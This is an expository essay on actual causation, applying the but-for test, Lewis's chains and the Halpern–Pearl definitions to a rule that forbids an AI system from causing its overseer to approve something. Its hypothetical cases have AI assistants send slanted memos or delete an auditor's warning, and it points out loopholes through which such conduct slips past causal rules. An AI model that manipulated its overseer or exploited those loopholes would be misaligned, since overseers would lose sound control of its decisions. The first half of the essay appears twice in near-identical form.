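# Actual causation puzzles in formal definitions of AI influence and responsibility

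## Causal models, the but-for test and its counterexamples

Actual causation is the relation between a particular event and a particular outcome it brought about, such as a spark and the fire it started. Courts need the concept to decide who is liable for a loss, engineers need it to explain a breakdown, and people who write rules for AI systems need it to make those rules precise. For example, a rule might forbid an AI system from causing its overseer (the person or board that decides about the system or its proposals) to approve something. Nobody can check whether the system followed this rule, or train a system to follow it, without first defining "cause".

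The usual first answer is a counterfactual test, under which the system caused the approval if the overseer would not have approved had the system acted otherwise. Lawyers call this the but-for test. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2000) traces the idea to David Hume, who wrote in 1748 that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". The test works most of the time, but philosophers have known for decades of small, ordinary cases in which it fails, typically because something else would have brought about the same outcome. AI systems that work in teams, or as many copies of one model, seem likely to produce such cases often.

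### Structural causal models

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations that define how each variable depends on the others. Factors outside the model determine the values of the background variables, which the modeler takes as given. Every other variable has exactly one equation. A context, or setting, assigns a value to every background variable. If no variable depends on itself through other variables, the context determines the values of all the remaining variables, which can be computed in order.

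The equals sign in such a model works like an assignment in a computer program. In an example from Halpern and Pearl, X = Y + U, where U is a background variable. If U is 2 and Y is 3, X is 5. The equation also implies that if Y had been 4, X would have been 6. To compute this, one intervenes on Y, which means replacing Y's equation with Y = 4, leaving the other equations unchanged and solving again. Intervening on X does not change Y, because Y's equation does not contain X.

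This asymmetry rules out what philosophers call backtracking, as in "if the overseer had refused, the assistant must have kept quiet". People do talk this way, but a counterfactual theory of causation cannot allow it, because effects would then count as causes of their own causes. Collins, Hall and Paul explain in *Counterfactuals and Causation* that one may not infer from the absence of an effect that its cause was absent too.

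Halpern and Pearl argue that their definition of causation is not circular, even though it uses models that already contain causes. They say the equations in a model hold general knowledge, such as the fact that lightning can start forest fires, and the definition uses this knowledge to work out what caused a particular fire. Halpern's *Actual Causality* gives the example that the claim that smoking causes cancer is about general causation, while the claim that Willard got cancer because he smoked for thirty years is about actual causation.

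Both kinds of claim come up with overseers. "Slanted memos raise approval rates" is a general claim, which a developer could test by randomly assigning slanted and honest memos to many overseers. "This memo caused Tuesday's approval" is a claim about actual causation, and an average effect across overseers can't establish whether it is true. Hitchcock (2007) points out in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason* that prediction and control need only the model's equations, which are enough to compute what any intervention would do. People make judgments of actual causation afterwards, when they ask whose action was responsible.

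All such judgments are relative to a model. In Halpern and Pearl's framework, only a variable with its own equation can be a cause, so a modeler who leaves oxygen in the background has ruled it out as a cause of the fire. In another of their examples, the doctor assigned to a patient, Billy, forgets to treat him, and the hospital's 99 other doctors don't treat him either. If the model includes a variable for each of the other doctors, their omissions also become causes of Billy's illness. Halpern and Pearl count this dependence on the model as a strength, because it turns a dispute about causes into a dispute about which model better describes the situation. But whoever models an AI system and its overseer has also partly decided, before applying any test, who can be at fault.

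### The but-for test

Let M be a model and u a context. An event X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome φ in M and u when two conditions hold:

1. X = x and φ are both true in M and u.
2. X has some other possible value x′ such that φ becomes false after an intervention that sets X to x′.

In the field's notation, the second condition is (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′]¬φ, where the square brackets contain the intervention and ¬ means "not".

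Whether an act passes the but-for test can depend on which alternatives count as "some other possible value." *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) shows this with a poisoning in which one full dose is fatal. Jane gives Bob half a dose, Julie gives him a full one, and Bob dies. If Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, neither woman is a but-for cause: without Jane's half, Julie's dose still kills Bob, and if Julie gives half, the two halves still make a full dose. If Julie could also have given nothing, her dose becomes a but-for cause, although both women acted exactly as before. A rule for AI systems is likewise incomplete until it specifies what the system could have done instead, such as staying silent, sending an honest memo, or sending a slightly less slanted one.

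Whether something is a but-for cause also depends on how the outcome is described. In an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, heavy rain in April saves a forest from burning in May, and lightning burns it down in June. Without the rain, the forest would have burned in May instead. So the rain is a but-for cause of the forest burning in June, but not of it burning at all. Halpern and Pearl reach the same answer with their more elaborate definition. Similarly, an assistant that asks for another week of review may cause an approval to happen on the 14th without causing the approval itself.

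### Four versions of the approval case

Two AI assistants, A and B, can each send the overseer a slanted memo in favor of a proposal. A = 1 means assistant A sends its memo or is ready to send it, and likewise for B. O = 1 means the overseer approves the proposal, and O = 0 means the overseer refuses it. ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". The overseer approves in all four versions below.

| Version | Equations | Actual values | After the intervention | But-for causes of O = 1 |
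|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | O = A | A = 1, O = 1 | A ← 0 gives O = 0 | A = 1 |
| Overdetermined | O = A ∨ B | A = B = 1, O = 1 | A ← 0 gives O = 1; B ← 0 gives O = 1 | neither memo |
| Preempted | R_A = A; R_B = B ∧ ¬R_A; O = R_A ∨ R_B | A = B = 1, R_A = 1, R_B = 0, O = 1 | A ← 0 gives R_B = 1 and O = 1; B ← 0 gives O = 1 | neither memo |
| Switch | C1 = S; C2 = ¬S; O = C1 ∨ C2 | S = 1, C1 = 1, C2 = 0, O = 1 | S ← 0 gives C2 = 1 and O = 1 | not S = 1 |

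People who write rules usually have a simple case in mind, in which one assistant sends one memo and the overseer would have refused without it. Under the but-for test, the memo is a cause.

In the **overdetermined** case, both memos arrive, the overseer reads both, and either would have been enough. In Hitchcock's version of the classic two-assassin example, Assassin and Badgirl put identical lethal doses into the victim's coffee at the same moment. Neither poisoning is a but-for cause of the death, since the other dose would have killed the victim anyway. Hitchcock reports that most people, though not all, judge that each of the two caused the death. The philosopher David Lewis, whose theory of causation is discussed below, had no clear intuition about such cases and did not treat them as counterexamples.

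If we set both A and B to 0, the overseer refuses, so the two memos jointly pass the but-for test. But this does little to help someone decide what to do about assistant A. And if a rule forbids only but-for causes, two assistants that each send a sufficient memo both comply with it, even though either would have broken it by acting alone.

**Preempted.** Both assistants have sent their memos, but the overseer reads A's first, approves, and stops reading. R_A = 1 means that the overseer reads A's memo, and R_B = 1 means the same for B's. The case is based on a story that Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation*, made into a standard test for theories of causation. Two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. In Halpern and Pearl's equations for the story, Billy's rock hits if he throws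 and Suzy's rock has not hit. The equations in the table have the same form.

Almost everyone readily agrees that Suzy broke the bottle, and that assistant A got the approval while B's memo lay unread. But if A had sent nothing, the overseer would have read B's memo and approved anyway. The but-for test therefore correctly rules out B as a cause, but it also wrongly rules out A, the assistant that persuaded the overseer.

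Substituting the equations for R_A and R_B into the one for O gives O = A ∨ (B ∧ ¬A), which is logically equivalent to O = A ∨ B, the equation for the overdetermined version. A model with only the variables A, B and O is therefore the same for both versions, and no definition that uses only the model could distinguish them. Halpern and Pearl conclude that anyone who says one candidate was the cause and the other was not must be able to name a variable that would have had a different value if the other candidate had been the cause instead. In a shooting, this might be the side on which the bullet entered. For an overseer, it might be a log of which documents the overseer opened, and a developer who keeps no such log may be unable to say which assistant was the cause.

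**Switch.** A single assistant chooses which of two slanted memos to show the overseer, and either would win approval. S = 1 means the assistant shows the first memo and S = 0 the second, while C1 and C2 record which one the overseer sees. In the classic version, an electrical switch sends current down one of two wires that both lead to the same lamp, so its position makes no difference to whether the lamp lights. The but-for test does not count S as a cause of the approval, and many people think that is correct in this case.

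Still, an assistant that has just shown its overseer a slanted memo does not look innocent. I think most readers feel this discomfort because they imagine an option that the causal model leaves out.

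## Causal models, the but-for test and its counterexamples

Actual causation is the relation between a particular event and a particular outcome it brought about, such as a spark and a fire, or a memo and a decision. Courts need the concept to decide who is liable for a loss, engineers need it to explain a breakdown, and people who write rules for AI systems need it too. For example, a rule might forbid an AI system from causing its overseer (the person or board that decides about the system or its proposals) to approve something. Nobody can check whether the system followed this rule, or train a system to follow it, without first defining "cause".

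The usual first answer is that the system caused the approval if the overseer would not have approved had the system acted otherwise. Lawyers call this counterfactual test the but-for test. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2000) traces the idea to David Hume, who wrote in 1748 that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". The test usually works, but philosophers have known for decades of small, ordinary cases in which it fails, typically because something else would have brought about the same outcome. AI systems that work in teams, or as many copies of one model, seem likely to produce such cases often.

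### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of variables and equations that relate them. Factors outside the model fix the values of the background variables, and the modeler takes those values as given. Every other variable has exactly one equation, which determines its value from those of other variables. A context, or setting, assigns a value to every background variable. If no variable depends on itself through other variables, the rest can be computed one after another, so the context determines all their values.

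The equals sign in such a model works like an assignment in a computer program. In an example from Halpern and Pearl, X = Y + U, where U is a background variable. If U is 2 and Y is 3, X is 5. The equation also implies that if Y had been 4, X would have been 6. To compute this, we intervene on Y by replacing its equation with Y = 4, leaving the other equations unchanged and solving again. Intervening on X does not change Y, because Y's equation does not mention X.

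This asymmetry blocks what philosophers call backtracking, as in "if the overseer had refused, the assistant must have kept quiet". People do talk this way, but a counterfactual theory of causation cannot allow it. Collins, Hall and Paul explain in *Counterfactuals and Causation* that one may not infer from the absence of an effect that its cause was absent too. Otherwise effects would count as causes of their own causes.

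Halpern and Pearl say that the equations in a causal model hold general knowledge, such as the fact that lightning can start forest fires, and that their definition uses this knowledge to work out what caused a particular fire. This is their reply to the concern that the definition may be circular because its models already contain causes. In *Actual Causality*, Halpern classes "smoking causes cancer" as a claim about general causation and "Willard got cancer because he smoked for thirty years" as a claim about actual causation.

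Claims about influence on overseers can be general or actual. "Slanted memos raise approval rates" is a general claim, which a developer could test by randomly sending slanted or honest memos to many overseers. "This memo caused Tuesday's approval" is a claim of actual causation, and an average effect across overseers can't establish it. Hitchcock (2007) points out in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason* that prediction and control need only the model's equations, which are enough to compute the effect of any intervention. People judge actual causation afterwards, when they ask whose action was responsible.

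All such judgments are relative to a model. In Halpern and Pearl's framework, only a variable with its own equation can be a cause, so a modeler who leaves oxygen in the background has ruled it out as a cause of the fire. In another of their examples, a hospital doctor forgets to treat Billy, the patient assigned to him, and ninety-nine other doctors also fail to treat Billy. If the model includes a variable for each of the other doctors, their omissions become causes of Billy's illness too. Halpern and Pearl count this dependence on the model as a strength, because it turns a dispute about causes into a dispute about which model better describes the situation. It also means that whoever models an AI system and its overseer partly decides, before applying any test, who can be at fault.

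### The but-for test

Let M be a model and u a context. An event X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome φ in M and u when two conditions hold:

1. X = x and φ are both true in M and u.
2. X has some other possible value x′ such that φ becomes false after an intervention that sets X to x′.

In standard notation, the second condition is (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′]¬φ, where the square brackets contain the intervention and ¬ means "not".

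The result of the but-for test can depend on which alternatives count as "some other possible value". *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) shows this with a poisoning example in which one full dose is fatal. Jane gives Bob half a dose, Julie gives him a full dose, and Bob dies. If Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, neither woman's action is a but-for cause. Without Jane's half, Julie's full dose still kills Bob, and if Julie gives half, the two halves still add up to a full dose. If Julie could also have given nothing, her dose becomes a but-for cause, even though everyone acted exactly as before. A rule for AI systems is likewise incomplete until it specifies what the system could have done instead, such as staying silent, sending an honest memo, or sending a slightly less slanted one.

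The but-for test's answer also depends on how the outcome is described. In an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, heavy rain in April saves a forest from burning in May, and lightning burns it down in June. Without the rain, the forest would have burned in May instead. So the rain is a but-for cause of the forest's burning in June, but not of its burning at all. Halpern and Pearl's more elaborate definition gives the same answer. By the same reasoning, an assistant that asks for another week of review may cause an approval on the 14th without causing the overseer to approve.

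### Four versions of the approval case

Two AI assistants, A and B, can each send the overseer a slanted memo in favor of a proposal. A = 1 means assistant A sends its memo or is ready to send it, and likewise for B. O = 1 means the overseer approves the proposal, and O = 0 means the overseer refuses it. ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". The overseer approves in all four versions of this approval case.

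| Version | Equations | Actual values | After the intervention | But-for cause of O = 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | O = A | A = 1, O = 1 | A ← 0 gives O = 0 | A's memo is |
| Overdetermined | O = A ∨ B | A = B = 1, O = 1 | A ← 0 gives O = 1; B ← 0 gives O = 1 | Neither memo is |
| Preempted | R_A = A; R_B = B ∧ ¬R_A; O = R_A ∨ R_B | A = B = 1, R_A = 1, R_B = 0, O = 1 | A ← 0 gives R_B = 1 and O = 1; B ← 0 gives O = 1 | Neither memo is |
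| Switch | C1 = S; C2 = ¬S; O = C1 ∨ C2 | S = 1, C1 = 1, C2 = 0, O = 1 | S ← 0 gives C2 = 1 and O = 1 | The choice S = 1 is not |

Someone who writes a rule probably has the plain but-for test in mind. If one assistant sends one memo and the overseer would have refused without it, the memo is a cause.

In the overdetermined version, both memos arrive, the overseer reads both, and either alone would have been enough. In Hitchcock's telling of the classic example, two assassins, called Assassin and Badgirl, put identical lethal doses of poison into the victim's coffee at the same moment. Neither poisoning is a but-for cause of the death, since the other dose would have killed the victim anyway. Hitchcock reports that most people judge that each poisoning caused the death. The philosopher David Lewis had no clear intuition about such cases and did not treat them as counterexamples.

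Intervening to set both A and B to 0 makes the overseer refuse, so the two memos jointly pass the but-for test. This is little help to someone who has to decide what to do about assistant A. In practice, if a rule forbids only but-for causes, two assistants that each send a sufficient memo both comply with it, though either acting alone would have broken it.

In the preempted version, both memos are on the desk, but the overseer reads A's first, approves, and stops reading. R_A = 1 means that the overseer reads A's memo, and R_B = 1 means that the overseer reads B's. The original example is a story that Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* uses to show how mundane the problem is. Suzy and Billy, two children with good aim, both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Halpern and Pearl's equations for the story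 have the same form as those in the table. In them, Billy's rock hits the bottle if he throws and Suzy's rock has not hit it.

Almost everyone readily agrees that Suzy broke the bottle, and that assistant A got the approval while B's memo went unread. Yet if A had sent nothing, the overseer would have read B's memo and approved anyway. The but-for test therefore correctly rules out B as a cause, but it also wrongly rules out A, which persuaded the overseer.

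Substituting the equations for R_A and R_B into the one for O gives O = A ∨ (B ∧ ¬A), which is logically equivalent to O = A ∨ B, the equation for the overdetermined version. A model with only the variables A, B and O is therefore the same for both versions, and no definition that works from the model alone could separate them. Halpern and Pearl conclude that anyone who says one candidate was the cause and the other was not must be able to name a variable that would have had a different value if the candidates' roles had been reversed. In a shooting, this might be the side on which the bullet entered, and for an overseer, it might be a log of which documents the overseer opened.

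In the switch version, a single assistant chooses which of two slanted memos to show the overseer, and either would win approval. The assistant shows the first memo if S = 1 and the second if S = 0, and C1 and C2 record which one the overseer sees. In the classic original, an electrical switch sends current down one of two wires to the same lamp, so flipping it changes the route but not whether the lamp lights. By the but-for test, the choice of memo did not cause the approval, and many people think this is correct.

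Still, an assistant that has shown its overseer a slanted memo does not look innocent. Much of that impression probably comes from imagining an option the model leaves out. If S has a third value, for showing neither memo, the approval depends on S again, just as Bob's death depended on Julie's dose once she could have given nothing. With only the two options, the switch is a bigger problem for attempts to repair the but-for test than for the test itself.

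### Lewis's chain of dependences

Lewis proposed the best-known repair in 1973. As Collins and colleagues state it, c causes e if a chain of events leads from c to e and each event after c would not have occurred without the one before it. This means c can cause e even if e would have occurred without c.

This deals well with early preemption, where something cuts off the backup cause before the outcome occurs. In Gunnar Björnsson's example from *How Effects Depend on Their Causes*, you push an elevator button, and somebody next to you would have pushed it if they hadn't seen you do so. Your push caused the elevator to stop, although it would have stopped anyway.

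In an early-preemption version of the approval case, assistant B watches A and sends a memo only if A does not. The equations are B = ¬A, R_A = A and O = R_A ∨ B, where R_A is the overseer's reading of A's memo and O is the approval. With A = 1, the approval does not depend on A, because B would have sent a memo if A had not. But the overseer's reading of A's memo depends on A's sending it, and the approval depends on that reading. If R_A is set to 0 while A stays at 1, as if the memo had been lost, B still sends nothing because it saw A send, and the overseer, having received no memo, refuses. A's memo is therefore a cause, because a complete chain of dependence runs from A to R_A to O. This result requires the ban on backtracking. Without it, one could reason that if the overseer had not read A's memo, A must not have sent it, so B would have sent its own and the overseer would still have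 approved.

In the preempted version from the table, setting R_A to 0 makes the overseer turn to B's memo, so R_B becomes 1 and O stays at 1. The only other intermediate variable is R_B, which is actually 0, and setting it to 1 also leaves O at 1. The approval therefore doesn't depend on any step between A and itself, so the chain of dependence has no last link. This is a case of late preemption, in which the backup process is still under way until the successful one finishes, as Billy's rock is still in the air when the bottle breaks.

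The chain fails even without separate variables for whose rock hits. Halpern and Pearl check this with a second model that records only, at each moment, whether a rock hits the bottle and whether the bottle is broken. In that model, whether the bottle is broken at the second moment depends neither on whether it was broken at the first nor on whether a rock hits it at the second.

Early and late preemption can differ very little. Suppose the overseer discards B's memo on opening A's, before deciding whether to approve. We can add a variable P for being persuaded by A's memo, with P = R_A and O = P ∨ R_B. If we set P to 0, R_B stays at 0 because the overseer has already opened A's memo and discarded B's. The overseer then refuses, which restores the chain of dependence, so on Lewis's account A caused the approval. It is hard to believe that an assistant's responsibility should depend on whether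 the overseer discarded the second memo just before the decision or at the moment of it.

Under overdetermination, no chain of but-for dependence links A's memo to the approval. Adding intermediate steps does not create one, because if any of them failed, the approval would still come about through B's memo, which the overseer read to the end.

Hall calls it a nonstarter to answer cases like these by describing the outcome more precisely. Suzy's throw made the bottle break slightly earlier than Billy's would have, so perhaps that particular breaking does depend on her. But a gust of wind that nudges Suzy's rock also changes when and how the bottle breaks, and nobody would say that the wind broke it. Hall also passes on a case from the philosopher Stephen Yablo in which Billy throws a "Smart Rock", built to make sure the bottle shatters in exactly the way and at exactly the time that it does.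 The Smart Rock never has to intervene because Suzy's throw is just right, so her throw causes the breaking without affecting its time or manner. Approvals can come close to this. If a board votes yes at its Thursday meeting on a form with one box to tick, the approval may look the same whichever memo the board read.

The chain account also makes causation transitive, so if c causes d and d causes e, then c causes e. Hitchcock gives a counterexample. Assassin poisons Victim's coffee, Bodyguard responds by adding an antidote, and Victim survives. The antidote depends on the poisoning, and the survival depends on the antidote, so on the chain account the poisoning caused Victim to survive. Lewis accepted that conclusion, though most people do not.

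The switch has the same feature, since C1 depends on S and O depends on C1. If C1 is set to 0 while S stays at 1, C2 stays at 0 and the overseer refuses. On the chain account, the choice of memo therefore caused the approval. The repair adds a cause where many people see none, and it still yields none in the overdetermined version or in the preempted version as given in the table.

### Dependence and production

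Hall argues that these failures are to be expected because the word "cause" covers two relations. One is dependence, in which the effect would not have occurred without the cause. The other is production, in which the cause helps to bring about the effect. Suzy's throw produces the breaking of the bottle, although the breaking does not depend on it. Likewise, assistant A in the preempted version and each assistant in the overdetermined version produce the approval, although it does not depend on any one of them.

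Dependence can also occur without production, in what Hall calls double prevention. Suzy is flying a bomber toward a target. Far away, Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot down Suzy. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but nothing passes from Billy to Suzy or to the target, and Suzy never learns that anything happened.

Hall's argument relies on three principles that philosophers use to defend counterfactual theories against preemption cases: transitivity, locality and what he calls intrinsicness. Locality is the principle that an unbroken series of events in space and time connects a cause to its effect. Under intrinsicness, whether a process is causal depends on the process itself and the laws of nature, not on its surroundings. This explains rather well why people are so sure that assistant A's memo caused the approval, because the route from that memo to the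 approval is just what it would have been without a second memo.

Double prevention conflicts with all of these principles. No unbroken series of events connects Billy's shot with the bombing. Facts elsewhere, such as whether the enemy pilot's base was going to order an attack, determine whether the bombing depends on the shot. Chains of such dependences also lead to absurd results. In another of Hall's stories, Billy runs to stop Suzy from breaking a window and trips over a root. If he had not run, he would not have tripped, and if he had not tripped, he would have stopped her. If dependence is causation and causation is transitive, his attempt to save the window helped cause it to break. Hall concludes that no single relation satisfies all the principles. He says he is less sure how to analyze production.

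The distinction between dependence and production affects what the rule about overseers forbids. Suppose an assistant deletes an auditor's warning that would have led the overseer to refuse. Let D = 1 stand for the deletion, with W = ¬D for the warning's arrival and O = ¬W for the approval. If D is set to 0, the overseer refuses, so the approval depends on the deletion. But the assistant sent the overseer nothing, and on Hall's account it is at least doubtful that it produced the approval. Whoever wrote the rule presumably wanted to forbid both deleting warnings and sending slanted memos, but reading "cause" as production permits the deletion, and reading it as dependence permits a slanted memo whenever a colleague has another one ready that would be sufficient for approval.

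Halpern and Pearl deny that dependence and production require separate notions of causation. Under their definition, one tests whether the outcome depends on the candidate cause while holding certain other variables fixed, and they argue that this captures something of both. In a recent survey, *Metaphysics of Causation*, Kistler (2025) finds that none of the main approaches gives a complete reductive analysis of causation, though some distinguish several useful concepts, including actual cause.

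## The Halpern–Pearl definitions of actual cause

In the preempted version of the approval case, the but-for test misses assistant A's role because the overseer would have turned to B's memo if A had sent nothing. Suppose we repeat the test but keep B's memo unread, as it actually was. If A sends nothing, the overseer reads no memo and refuses, so the approval does depend on A's memo.

The Halpern–Pearl definitions all test whether the outcome depends on a candidate cause while holding some other variables fixed, but they differ over the values at which one may fix them. Those values must be limited, because otherwise we could set A to 0, find that the approval now depends on B's memo, and conclude that a memo nobody read caused the approval. Halpern and Pearl set a limit in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) replaced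 it with a simpler and stricter one.

### Three versions of one definition

X can be one variable or several. In all three versions, X = x is an actual cause of φ in model M and context u when three conditions hold:

- AC1: X = x and φ are both true in M and u.
- AC2: φ depends on X in a test that the definition permits.
- AC3: X is minimal, so no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC3 excludes irrelevant events from a cause. Without it, if dropping a match caused a fire, dropping the match and sneezing would also count as a cause. The versions of the definition differ only in AC2.

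In the 2001 version, we divide the variables that have equations into two groups, Z and W. Z contains X and is meant to contain the variables that carry its influence to φ. W contains the rest. AC2 holds if there is such a division, an alternative value x′ for X and a set of values w′ for W that satisfy two requirements:

- (a) With W at w′, changing X to x′ makes φ false. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w′]¬φ.
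- (b) With W at w′ but X at its actual value, φ still comes about, even if we return some or all of the variables in Z to their actual values. If Z′ is the group we return and z* its actual values, this means (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w′, Z′ ← z*]φ, whichever group we pick.

Requirement (a) is the but-for test with W set to w′, which may differ from its actual values. Requirement (b) checks that changing W has not interfered with the process that actually led to φ.

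The 2005 version keeps (a) and strengthens (b). Now φ must also survive if we set only some of the variables in W to their new values and leave the others alone:

- (b, 2005) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w′, Z′ ← z*]φ for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z

The 2015 version drops (b) altogether. Instead it allows W to have only its actual values, w*:

- (a, 2015) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w*]¬φ

Here (b) would be redundant, because setting X and W to the values they already have changes nothing. A witness consists of the variables in W, the values we hold them at, and the alternative value x′. If a single event is a but-for cause, W can be empty, and Halpern proves that the event is then a cause under all three versions.

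In the two older versions, condition (b) requires φ to remain true but lets the variables in Z change. Halpern and Pearl explain why with a vote in which two people support a measure that needs only one vote, and a machine counts the total. To show that one vote was a cause, we set the other to 0, which changes the total from 2 to 1. If the definition did not allow that change, neither vote would be a cause, merely because the model includes the machine's count.

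### The loader and the 2005 revision

Hopkins and Pearl found the example that forced the first revision. A prisoner dies (D = 1) if a loader loads the first gunman's gun (L = 1) and that gunman shoots (F = 1), or if a second gunman loads and shoots his own gun (G = 1), so D = (L ∧ F) ∨ G. In fact, the loader loads the gun, the first gunman doesn't shoot, and the second gunman kills the prisoner, so L = 1, F = 0 and G = 1.

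The loader plainly did not cause this death, but he is a cause under the 2001 definition. If we put F and G in W and set F to 1 and G to 0, the prisoner dies when L = 1 and lives when L = 0, which satisfies both (a) and (b). The 2005 definition rejects this witness because it also requires that the prisoner still die when L = 1 and we change only G. With G at 0 and F at its actual value of 0, nobody shoots and the prisoner lives. The 2015 definition gives the same result in fewer steps. It lets us hold variables only at their actual values, so we cannot set F to 1 or G to 0, and with G at 1 the prisoner dies whatever the loader does.

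The same structure could easily arise among AI assistants. One assistant drafts a slanted memo for a second to send, the second never sends it, and a third wins the approval with its own memo. Under the 2001 definition, the unused draft would count as a cause of the approval.

### From 2005 to 2015

The 2005 version still lets us imagine other agents doing things they never did, and this produces some strange causes. Halpern reports an example from Jonathan Livengood in which candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. Everyone who voted for A is a cause of the victory, and B's supporters are not. But if there is a third candidate, C, who receives no votes, the 2001 and 2005 definitions make B's two supporters causes of A's victory. The witness is a situation in which eight of A's voters switch to C, leaving A with 9 votes and C with 8. If one of B's supporters also switched to C, A would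 only tie. So if a review board voted 17 to 2 to approve a proposal, adding an unused "defer" box to the ballot would make the two opponents causes of the approval. The 2015 definition doesn't count them as causes.

The two definitions also give different verdicts about advisers of different rank. In an example that Halpern and Pearl take from the literature, a major and a sergeant both shout "Charge!", and a corporal who always obeys the higher rank charges. Some philosophers hold that only the major caused the charge, but Halpern and Pearl's intuition is that both did. In their simplest model, both are causes under the 2005 definition, because the sergeant's order would have mattered if the major had been silent. Under the 2015 definition, only the major's order is a cause in the same model. It is a but-for cause, since the corporal would have obeyed an order from the major to retreat,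 and the sergeant's order makes no difference while the major's stands. An overseer who always follows the senior of two assistants is in the corporal's position. But if each assistant can only recommend approval or stay silent, the case becomes ordinary overdetermination, and the verdict changes again.

### The approval case under the three definitions

The 2001 and 2005 definitions give the same results for all three difficult versions of the approval case.

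| Version and candidate | 2001 and 2005 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Overdetermined, A = 1 | Cause, with B set to 0 | Part of the joint cause A = 1 ∧ B = 1, with nothing held fixed |
| Overdetermined, B = 1 | Cause, with A set to 0 | Part of the same joint cause |
| Preempted, A = 1 | Cause, with B set to 0 or R_B held at 0 | Cause, with R_B held at 0 |
| Preempted, B = 1 | Not a cause | Neither a cause nor part of one |
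| Switch, S = 1 | Cause, with C2 held at 0 | Cause, with C2 held at 0 |

The preempted version shows what (b) is for. To make the approval depend on B's memo, we have to set A to 0, so that the overseer turns to B. But (b) lets us return R_B to its actual value of 0. The overseer then reads nothing and refuses even though B sent its memo, so the witness fails. Under the 2015 definition, we only need to check that the overseer read A's memo. Because it did, we can't hold R_A at 0, and the overseer approves whatever B does.

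All three definitions count the switch as a cause, which many people find wrong, because if C2 stays at 0 while S changes to 0, the assistant chooses the second memo but the overseer sees neither, and refuses. This result depends on the choice of variables. Halpern and Pearl discuss a train that can reach its station by either of two tracks. If a single variable records which track the train takes, flipping the switch does not cause the arrival, because the train arrives for either value. With one variable per track, the flip is a cause. They defend the difference by arguing that two variables describe separate mechanisms, either of which could fail. Similarly, if a chosen memo could get lost on its way to the overseer, then choosing the memo that arrived did make some difference.

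The definitions give different results for a third model of the tracks, whose variables represent whether each track is blocked. When neither track is blocked, the 2001 and 2005 definitions still make the flip a cause of the arrival, because the other track could have been blocked. The 2015 definition doesn't count the flip as a cause, because the other track was not actually blocked.

### Joint causes and rules for one agent

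In the overdetermined version, the 2015 definition does not let us suppose that B's memo is missing when we test A, or the reverse. Changing either memo alone therefore never changes the outcome, but changing both does. The pair satisfies AC3 because neither change is enough by itself, so A = 1 ∧ B = 1 is a cause and each memo is only part of it.

Halpern sees this as an advantage because the 2015 definition distinguishes an overseer who needed both memos before approving (O = A ∧ B) from one who needed only one. If the overseer had needed both, each memo would have been a but-for cause. The older definitions call each memo a cause in either situation. In a more practical example, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant in a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. Under the 2015 definition, each company is a cause if it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, but only the two together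 are if it takes 50. If it takes 80, the 2015 definition counts company A alone, while the older definitions may also count B, depending on whether A could have dumped some intermediate amount, such as 50 kilograms.

Under the 2015 definition, the rule "Do not cause the overseer to approve", addressed to one assistant, permits both memos in the overdetermined version, so it has the same gap as the but-for test. The obvious repair is to forbid being a cause or part of a cause. Halpern notes that what people ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause under his definition. The repaired rule covers both assistants in the overdetermined version and still does not cover the assistant whose memo went unread. It is also no broader than a rule based on the older definitions, since Halpern proves that any part of a cause under the 2015 definition is a cause under both older ones.

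Adding variables to the model can change the result, however. Suppose we add three that say whether A's memo alone, B's memo alone or both memos together persuaded the overseer. In the actual situation the first two are 0 and the third is 1. If we hold the first two at 0 and set A to 0, the third becomes 0 as well, and the overseer refuses. A's memo is now a full cause, and so is B's. If we instead add only N = B ∧ ¬A, for "B's memo alone", with O = A ∨ N, then holding N at 0 makes A's memo a cause, and B's memo is no longer even part of one. Halpern, who works through both models for a forest fire, considers these results a feature, because the choice of variables shows which differences the modeler cares about. This flexibility is less welcome in an incident report, where a developer could shift all the blame to one assistant by choosing which fields to log.

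A variant of the loader example by Sander Beckers, a critic of these definitions, reveals another problem with the repaired rule. Suppose the second gunman fires exactly when the first does not, so G = ¬F. The events are the same as before. The prisoner still dies if we change only L, because the second gunman fires, or only F, because the first gunman fires a loaded gun. But if we set L to 0 and F to 1, the first gunman fires an empty gun, the second does not fire, and the prisoner lives. So L = 1 ∧ F = 0 is a cause under the 2015 definition, and the loader is part of it. By Halpern's theorem, the loader is then a full cause under the 2001 definition and under the 2005 one, which Halpern and Pearl had revised to exclude him.

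By loading the gun, the loader removed the prisoner's only way to survive and so made his death certain, whoever fired. This gives the verdict some support, but it doesn't show that the loader caused the death that occurred, which came from a bullet in another man's gun. Likewise, if one assistant drafts a memo that its colleague never sends, and a third assistant speaks up only because the colleague kept quiet, then under the repaired rule the first assistant is to blame for a draft that nobody read. A developer might well want to prohibit such drafts, but would do better to prohibit them directly than to rely on this rule.

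### Models with the same equations

A more general objection to every definition that uses only the equations and the actual values is that two stories can share both and still seem to require different verdicts about what caused the outcome.

The approval case contains such a pair. Early preemption, in which B sends a memo only if A does not, has the equations R_A = A, B = ¬A and O = R_A ∨ B. The switch has C1 = S, C2 = ¬S and O = C1 ∨ C2. Renaming A as S, R_A as C1 and B as C2 makes the models identical. But nearly everyone says that A's memo caused the approval, while many people deny that the choice between two equally effective memos did. No definition that uses only the equations can match both judgments, and both events are causes under all three Halpern–Pearl definitions.

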